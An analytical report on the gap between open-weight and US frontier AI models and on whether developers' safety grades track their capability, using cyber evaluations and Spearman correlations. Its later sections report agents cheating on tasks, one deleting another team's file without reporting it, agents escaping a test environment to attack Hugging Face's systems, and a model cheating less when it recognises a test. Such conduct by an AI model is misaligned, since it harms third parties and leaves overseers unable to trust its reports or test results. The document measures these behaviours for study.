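On 23 July, a week after the launch, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its two main tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known software flaws and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The other, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

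| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyber work in June, but it was far behind the American models. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven.

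K3's failure to reach the most severe outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tasks were independent, a model with a true success rate above 7 percent would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing all of them. The ten attempts at the simulated attack are weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true success rate of anything up to about 45 percent.

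The institutes called their results preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests. They combined cyber results into an aggregate score with a method like the one in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but K3's aggregate comes from ExploitBench alone. It therefore has a wider interval than the other models' scores and measures only the ability to develop attacks from known flaws.

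The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. A higher limit might have helped K3, which Mowshowitz says is slow and uses many tokens, but using more tokens would have made the attack more expensive.

The institutes switched off the safeguards on the closed American models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. K3's own safeguards didn't block any of the work. The comparison therefore fairly measures what each developer can build, but an ordinary customer of the American companies would get much less help with an attack than the scores suggest.

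In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire contrasted this assessment with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. The assessment refutes the claim for this kind of cyber work, but it doesn't show how K3 compared in coding or office work, which the institutes did not test.

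### Distillation and other explanations

One proposed explanation for K3's uneven results is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but their terms of service forbid rivals to distill those models. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. McGuire says K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask. Neither the Axios article nor The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* includes a reply from Moonshot.

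The Decoder explains how distillation could produce this pattern. A model trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of examples of programming, general knowledge and agent work but very few of cyberattacks, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with them. It could therefore match Claude on ordinary benchmarks and still do badly on ExploitBench.

This is plausible, but open-weight models are also behind in areas that no safeguard blocks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a September 2026 finding that they were about seven months behind closed models at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Cyber skills also overlap with ordinary coding skills, so some should carry over from distilled programming answers. Mowshowitz cites a private cyber benchmark on which K3 performed about as well as GPT-5.5, one tier below Sol. K3's weakness may therefore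 lie mainly in the hardest kinds of attack.

Fable had also been publicly available for only 37 days when Moonshot launched K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last weeks of training. Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models for much longer.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that distillation explains K3's performance. His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI has long accused Chinese developers of distillation and has an interest in making that accusation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also argued that K3 proved Chinese capabilities were real. These arguments concern K3's strengths, and distillation could still help explain why it is weaker in one field than in others, even if Moonshot did most of the work itself. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but is far from the whole explanation.

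A different explanation is the model's size. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to a commenter on Mowshowitz's post. Another commenter estimated that Opus 4.8 uses about 650 billion, and predicted that K3 would fall short of Opus on agent tasks that Moonshot had not been able to train it on thoroughly. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, so the comparison is partly guesswork, but the prediction fits K3's results, which were best on web pages and office software, where training tasks are easy to build.

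Cloutier and colleagues found a similar mismatch. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their combination of four agent benchmarks, but they preferred Fable for daily use. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools, such as Claude Code, and partly to training aimed at public benchmarks. ExploitBench is public too, so K3's poor result there suggests that Moonshot concentrated on other subjects. According to Interconnects, closed models tend to be more robust than open-weight models with similar scores.

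The American models in the comparison may also have been older than their release dates suggested. US officials had delayed the public release of the latest American models by several weeks over fears of hacking, and scaling01 thought Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger successors. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than seven weeks after K3's launch. However, Cloutier and colleagues note that such delays are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, while Anthropic waited about 114 days to release Fable 5, if it finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. Delays therefore don't explain why the gap was smaller in 2026 than in earlier years.

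### Estimates from July to December

Shortly before it tested K3, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. K3 later beat GLM-5.2 on both of the joint tests, so it may have been at the short end of the four-to-seven-month range. Mowshowitz warns, though, that this range comes from narrow tasks, where open-weight models are strongest and the benchmark is close to saturation.

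In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, based on its cybersecurity index, where the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 rather than K3. The earlier estimate of four to seven months came from a different group using different tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap had grown. Epoch's general index had shown an average gap of four months. A Mozilla report in September also arrived at four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

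Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its API on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 and two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) wrote that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. The October revision of the index soon put K3.1 Pro much further behind the leader.

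Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoided the effect of such revisions by measuring lags on Artificial Analysis' fixed scale, the Progress Index. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. That lag dates back to 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 was at least level with K3 on this scale. The Intelligence Index had put K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 in July. K3's lag was about six weeks on the Intelligence Index and about three months on the Progress Index, although the same firm produces both.

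K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, which Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. K3.1 Pro was therefore 52 days behind if we count to its API launch, 64 days if we count to the release of its weights on 4 November, and 93 days if we count to Raschka's article of 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, although Amazon had released its weights only two days before the article. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

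K3.1 Pro also provides a rough check on scaling01's July forecast that Moonshot would need 7.1 to 10.6 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. scaling01 judged Fable 5 to be about as capable as Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index 6.5 months after Mythos Preview's announcement, slightly sooner than forecast. But the forecast used Epoch's index, on which Moonshot's models had looked weaker.

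The table lists these estimates by date. The lags for K3 are measured from its launch, except Raschka's, which is from the release of its weights.

| Measure | Model behind | Date in 2026 | Implied gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Kimi K3 | July | None, K3 was first | *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* |
| Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | July | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
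| Epoch's general index, preliminary | Kimi K3 | July | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3 | July | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Overall judgement | Kimi K3 | July | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |
| Joint cyber tests | Kimi K3 | July | 32% against 76%, no estimate in months | UK AISI and CAISI |
| British cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
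| Four agent benchmarks | Kimi K3 | August | None, K3 beat Fable 5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Furniture assembly | Open-weight models | September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Mozilla report | Chinese open-weight models | September | 4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | October | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | About 3 months | Raschka |
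| Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | December | About 6 months | Raschka |

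## Whether less cautious developers lead, measure by measure

If developers get ahead by neglecting precautions, those with the worst safety grades should rank highest. One broad set of grades is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The fourth edition, published in July, covers nine developers.

### How the panel grades developers

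The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and safety benchmark results. They also sent each developer a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

Seven outside experts then graded the evidence, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. Each graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They judged companies against fixed standards rather than against each other.

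| Domain | Indicators | What the experts look at | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, incidents, privacy, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for handling severe risks | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
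| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models, incidents and policy | B+ (Anthropic) |

Each letter grade stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. If an expert weights all indicators in a domain equally, each existential safety indicator counts for 1/24 of the total and each information sharing indicator for 1/60. The institute appears to round down when it converts scores to letters. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, just short of the 2.3 for a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is an F, just short of the 0.7 for a D-.

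The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the experts share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports. Their views probably lower every developer's grade more than they change the ranking.

### The grades beside four rankings

The nearest capability ranking that includes all nine developers is Epoch's, dated 1 September 2026. The next table leaves out Moonshot AI, which the institute didn't grade, and renumbers the remaining developers. The Arena column shows how many points each developer's best model was behind Anthropic's in March.

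| Developer | Safety score | Epoch's index | Points behind on Arena | Revenue, April to June | Downloads in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 1st | 0 | 1st | 9th |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2nd | Up to 22 | 2nd | 4th to 8th |
| Google | 2.01 (C) | 3rd | Up to 22 | – | 2nd |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | Joint 6th | – | – | 3rd |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 8th | 49 | – | 4th to 8th |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | 4th | At least 39 | – | 1st |
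| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 5th | Up to 22 | – | 4th to 8th |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | Joint 6th | 79 | – | 4th to 8th |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 9th | – | – | 4th to 8th |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have comparable revenue figures. Anthropic has the higher grade and now earns more, though OpenAI earned far more in 2025. Arena is less favourable to cautious developers. xAI has a failing grade, but in March voters would have preferred Anthropic's best model to xAI's at most 53% of the time.

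The download ranks are partly assumed. Hugging Face published 2026 totals for Alibaba, Google and Meta, and Anthropic ranks last because it releases no weights. The other five share places four to eight, on the assumption that none of them passed Meta's 227 million downloads.

### The correlation with capability

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a developer's two ranks and n is the number of developers, then

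ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Meta and DeepSeek tied for sixth place on Epoch's index, so each takes the average of sixth and seventh.

| Developer | Safety rank | Epoch rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 6.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 8 | −3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
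| DeepSeek | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 25.5, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 25.5) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 153/720 = 0.79.

If less cautious developers led on capability, ρ would be negative. Ranking nine developers at random would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about one time in fifty.

Most of the agreement comes from the top three developers, which have the same places in both rankings. Among the other six, ρ is only 0.27. The five developers from Google to Meta also scored too close together on Epoch's index to rank reliably, so ρ for all nine could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.90, depending on their true order.

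The result also depends on which companies the institute chose. It selected them partly by their Arena rankings in April and did not include Moonshot AI, which was third on Epoch's index. If the experts had graded Moonshot and put it last, ρ would have been 0.51.

Withheld models may bias the comparison the other way by making cautious developers look weaker, though withholding a model is not always the developer's own decision. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *New Model Releases from OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (July 2026) that OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request.

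Data on nine developers at one date are enough to reject the claim that the least cautious had the best models in mid-2026, but not to show whether caution helps or hurts a developer. A rich company can afford both more computing power and more safety researchers, which would produce a positive correlation between caution and model quality even if every precaution slowed the company down. A better test would follow the same developers over time, but the grades so far provide little evidence for one. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, which may explain part of its fall without any change in its practices.

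### American developers only

The match is closer among the five American developers, where only Meta and xAI swap places. That makes Σd² 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Epoch's scores for those two were one point apart, so the swap may be noise.

The calculation is almost meaningless for the three Chinese developers. Z.ai had the highest safety score and the lowest capability, which gives a ρ of −0.5. But Z.ai's safety score was only 0.01 above Alibaba's, and swapping the two scores would have made ρ +0.5.

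### The correlation with downloads

The same formula applies to downloads, where four developers have fixed ranks. Anthropic ranks first for safety and ninth for downloads, which adds 8² = 64. Alibaba ranks sixth for safety and first for downloads, which adds 5² = 25. Google and Meta add 1 each, for a subtotal of 91.

The other five developers add between 7 and 75, depending on their order. If their download ranks follow their safety grades as closely as possible, then

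ρ = 1 − (6 × 98) / 720 = 0.18.

If they run in the opposite order, then

ρ = 1 − (6 × 166) / 720 = −0.38.

Downloads are therefore nearly unrelated to the grades, or weakly related in the direction the claim predicts. Anthropic has a large effect on this result. Without it, ρ for the remaining eight developers would be between −0.12 and 0.69. Anthropic's last place in downloads doesn't show how many people would download Claude if they could.

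Counting only the American developers makes the correlation more negative. If OpenAI's open-weight models have more downloads than xAI's, as seems likely, the order by downloads is Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and ρ is −0.30.

### Only the first place

People who claim that less cautious developers lead often mean the company in first place, not the full ranking. The next table shows which company leads on each of eight measures, along with that company's grade from July.

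| Measure | Leader | Leader's safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index and the Intelligence Index, November 2026 | Anthropic | C+ |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | Anthropic | C+ |
| Share of Ramp's businesses that pay, October 2026 | Anthropic | C+ |
| Consumer users, August 2026 | OpenAI | C |
| Arena's text board, November 2026 | Google | C |
| Arena's front-end coding board, July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not graded |
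| Hugging Face downloads, 2026 | Alibaba | D- |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, November 2026 | DeepSeek | F |

The developer with the best safety grade leads on capability, revenue and business customers. The leaders among consumers and on Arena's text board have the next two best grades. Less cautious developers lead in downloads and in tokens on OpenRouter, where open weights and low prices help most.

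Releasing weights also lowers a developer's safety grade. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which a developer can hardly do once anyone can download the model. Because the same decision raises downloads and lowers the grade, a developer can have more downloads and a lower grade without any race between careless and careful companies.

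### Whether the grades reward publishing

Critics object that the grades measure how much a company publishes rather than how safe it is. The five developers that answered the survey have the five highest scores, and answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

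Company size matters less than openness. Alibaba and Meta are far larger than Anthropic but score much lower. Publishing does require staff, but a short safety framework would take little work, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not published one of any length.

One check is to leave out the information sharing domain, which keeps the nine developers in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba are too close to call. A second check uses only current harms, the domain that depends least on disclosure, where the experts look mostly at benchmark results and recorded incidents. There, Anthropic has a B-, OpenAI and Google a C, Z.ai and Alibaba a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. The correlation between these grades and Epoch's ranking is 0.78, almost the same as for the overall grades.

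Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe is itself a risk. This is a reasonable answer for a bank that adapts a Mistral model for its own staff, but it doesn't address people who download a model to remove its safeguards. It also doesn't explain Mistral's poor results on safety benchmarks, where Alibaba, which also releases weights, did better than the experts had expected.

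### Counting how often models cheat

Testing how models behave also avoids the problem of disclosure. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks and keeps the tasks private. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

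| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating | Developer's safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | C |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | F |
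| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | C |

The four open-weight models in the test, from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

Ranking developers by their best model gives the order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Z.ai and xAI. The safety grades give the same order with the first two swapped, so the rank correlation (ρ) is 0.90 for these five. The three highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index in November, Fable 5.2, Astra and Neon, were each their developer's least prone to cheating, or tied for it. By this measure too, the leaders on capability are not the least cautious.

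Google's rank depends on the model used. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Google would fall from third to last if developers were ranked by their worst model instead. A company-wide grade hides this difference, so someone choosing a model for an agent needs the figure for that model.

The order of the top two is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and other testers have found the opposite order. In July 2026 AISI reported how often models attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system outside the task. It used an AI monitor to search the records and treated the counts as lower bounds. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent.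 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. These models are older and the tasks narrower, so OpenAI may have improved since. The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

A low rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt opened by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher called the work very tentative, and it covered a single environment. But if Fable 5.2 can recognise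 Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1 percent is too low an estimate of its behaviour at work.

The leaders differ on other safety tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time against these models, compared with 64.7 percent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's newest models held up better than Gemini 4 Neon against users seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

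Cheating is also a fault that customers notice, so Gray Swan's results fit the view that careful work helps developers commercially. The results can't show whether developers also take costly precautions against catastrophes.

### Measured against an absolute standard

All the comparisons so far rank developers against each other, and the best of nine can still be far below what safety requires. The institute's experts thought this was true of existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. They found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy", and gave them higher grades only for their record of research and their support for outside researchers. One expert described Anthropic's plan as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

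The leaders have also weakened their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause on its own if its models reached certain danger thresholds, but in the third version of its safety policy it promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust requirements in response to rivals, Google DeepMind has in effect dropped an earlier pause commitment, and Meta has weakened its promises too. When the Future of Life Institute published the grades, Russell, one of the experts, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

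These conditions give the least cautious developers influence even when they do not lead. If four companies will hold back only as long as their rivals do, a fifth that ignores the rule can release all four from their promises, even if its models are weaker. Similarly, in the race model described at the start, the strongest team is the most careful but still takes far too much risk. On this view, less cautious developers do not lead the rankings, but competition still determines how cautious every developer is.

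In November 2026 critics judged Anthropic in particular by an absolute standard. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that led the effort, published the statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

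The signatories disagree about caution. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. But *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos and a leader of a movement to speed up AI, also signed. Some signatories have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which has a failing grade, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. The statement also accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one. Max Tegmark could therefore sign it without contradiction, although he chairs the institute whose experts had put Anthropic first in July.

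Anthropic has long answered criticism of this kind by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It supports the option of a slowdown, but only if other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. OpenAI has taken a similar position. The Future of Life Institute objects that the companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. As for whether Anthropic lobbies in its own interest, the lower computing threshold that its employee Sam McCandlish proposed for California's law would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, as well as more of its rivals'.

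The bet depends on two assumptions. The first is that the frontier would advance almost as fast without Anthropic. The rankings support this. OpenAI and Google were close behind in November, so a pause by Anthropic alone would probably have lost it the lead without slowing AI much. The second is that a careful developer at the front makes its rivals more careful, and the evidence for this is weaker. Developers have published fuller safety frameworks, as new laws in the United States and Europe also require, but four of them have weakened their pledges to pause. One of the institute's experts judged that Anthropic's own retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.
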